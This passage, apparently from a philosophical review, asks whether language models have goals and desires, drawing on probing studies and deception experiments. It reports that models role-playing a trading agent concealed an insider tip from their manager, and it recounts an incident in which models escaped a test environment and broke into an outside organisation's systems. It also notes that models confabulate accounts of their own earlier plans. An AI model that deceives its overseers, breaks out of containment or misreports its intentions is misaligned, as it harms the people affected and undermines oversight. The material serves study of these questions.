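Tests of behaviour can't distinguish a system that pursues an outcome it represents from one that only acts as if it did. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to address goal-directedness in both senses, behavioural and representational. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

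In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test because the researchers changed what having the key would achieve, and most of the time the model adapted as a system trying to reach the goal square would.

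But keys still attracted the model. With the door gone, 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They also trained a separate program, a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's hidden states. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its best estimate of the goal's location was on average less than two squares off. The reconstructed maps could explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% on average were optimal on the reconstructed one, as if the model had represented the goal in the wrong place and moved efficiently towards that place. But overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than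 the reconstructed one, so the probe had not recovered exactly what the model used.

A second probe estimated the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning and 41.5% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it also got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

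Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* why successful probing isn't enough to show that an internal state causes behaviour. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, someone with a sufficiently good instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't mean that the pond represented the word or used it. To show causation, researchers have to change the internal state while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes.

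Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's hidden states with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves didn't change when they replaced a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map. The moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the map appeared in the prompt or just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the map is much like giving it a different map, so the result is weak evidence about which internal state directs its steps. The planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence, because injecting a word at the line break changed the line leading up to that word.

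These probes also leave open whether the model has a goal. A model that represents where the goal square is has something like a belief. It would need the same information to describe the grid or to follow an instruction to avoid that square. A goal in the representational sense also requires a state that makes the model move towards the square. One could look for this state by keeping the map fixed, changing the instruction from "reach" to "avoid", and finding which internal differences make the model move away from the square instead of towards it.

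### Whose goal is an instructed goal?

The models in both experiments got their goals from the prompt. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that pursuing a goal under instruction, even by deceiving people, does not show that the goal is the model's own. Someone who reads a misleading script aloud may deceive a listener, but the strategy came from the script.

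Shkolnikov tested this with a scenario from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues, in which a model plays Alpha, a stock-trading system that trades on an insider tip and later has to report to its manager, Amy. Shkolnikov used two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured the probabilities they gave to true and false answers, because random sampling can produce a lie even when the model gave the truth a higher probability.

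In one experiment, the prompt said either that Amy already knew about the tip or that she didn't. A denial can mislead her only if she doesn't know. When she didn't, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This again resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, since the models responded to whether a lie could have its usual effect. But the size of the difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with one type of wording and 8 with the other.

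In another, the prompt told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. If the models had been pursuing returns, this instruction should have made them conceal the tip more often when hiding it protected the gains, and less often when hiding it would forfeit them. Gemma's concealment rose by 12 points in the first case but also by 3 points in the second. Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points. One explanation is that the models were playing a greedy trader without working out what would make money. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because the models fell below the required standard on checks of whether they had taken in the payoffs.

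A third experiment gave the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip. In some runs, it also told them how to hide it, by presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Spelling out this tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Much of the deception in this scenario therefore depended on what the experimenter had written, though this doesn't mean that models can't think of deceptive tactics themselves.

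Shkolnikov concludes that no known experiment establishes that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, because the prompt and the training data can always account for it. This is a fair warning about where goals come from, but it is too strict as a requirement for having one, because a goal can come from outside the system that has it. Shkolnikov allows that biological objectives can organise a Venus flytrap's behaviour, and the plant got those objectives from evolution. An employee can also earnestly pursue a sales target set by a manager.

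The origin of a goal also matters in practice because a goal that comes only from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes. In what Shkolnikov calls the Hugging Face incident, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into an outside organisation's systems. This shows that the whole system could work around barriers in pursuit of a goal, but not whether the models would have pursued such a goal without the test's instructions and the software that kept running them.

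Researchers would have to vary the instructions and the surrounding software, as well as the character, to find a goal that belongs to the model in this practical sense. Claude's preference for "heads" in the coin experiment is a modest candidate for such a goal, since it was not in the instructions.

### Criteria for desire and intention

Philosophers disagree about what such evidence must show before we can say that a model has desires. On the interpretationist view, good explanations of behaviour are enough. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation should make accurate predictions, apply to a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use.

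The explanation "the apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it predicts little because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. Explaining someone's trip to a café by their desire for coffee works much better. It suggests, for example, that they won't want another cup after drinking several but may want one tomorrow. Atomic physics could in principle predict the trip more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

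Lederman and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on next-word prediction and the model's weights may be correct, but in practice it hardly helps us work out what the model will say next. We can do that much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about what professors do. An interpretationist can therefore accept that a model is a next-word predictor and still hold that it has beliefs and desires.

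The view doesn't imply that every chatbot has a mind. ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a lookup table explains more of its behavior, including its mistakes, than treating it as having a mind. Lederman and Mahowald also accept that a model would have no beliefs at all if its answers about everything were radically inconsistent.

Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents are the most natural case for the interpretationist. Such an agent seems to have beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user's request, and an intention in the form of a plan it writes down and follows. But its goals come from the user, it usually starts each session without memories, and several stages of training influence its behaviour in conflicting ways. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can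 make a model behave very differently.

They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This fits the evidence that goals follow the prompt, but the goals would then last only as long as the conversation. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the different behaviour. That hypothesis needs an independent account of what pleases users. Without one, it could explain both a model that measures every block ten times and one that hurries to give an answer.

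A model may make up its later account of what it intended, as in the game of twenty questions. Shkolnikov ran a similar test, telling models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had the same text up to that question, so no run could have contained a choice that the others lacked. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. A coding agent's explanation of a plan it never wrote down is therefore poor evidence that it had such a plan.

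Representationalists require a state that represents the outcome and guides behaviour whatever the prompt, not just a useful explanation. Millière and Buckner argue that settling such a question requires identifying the mechanism responsible, which the label "next-token predictor" doesn't do. A researcher who finds that mechanism in a coding agent could change its represented goal from passing the tests to deleting them, then check whether the agent's plans change to match across many tasks.

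None of these criteria tests whether a system cares about the outcome, and a system can meet them without much intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald note that, according to many philosophical views, spiders and fish have desires.
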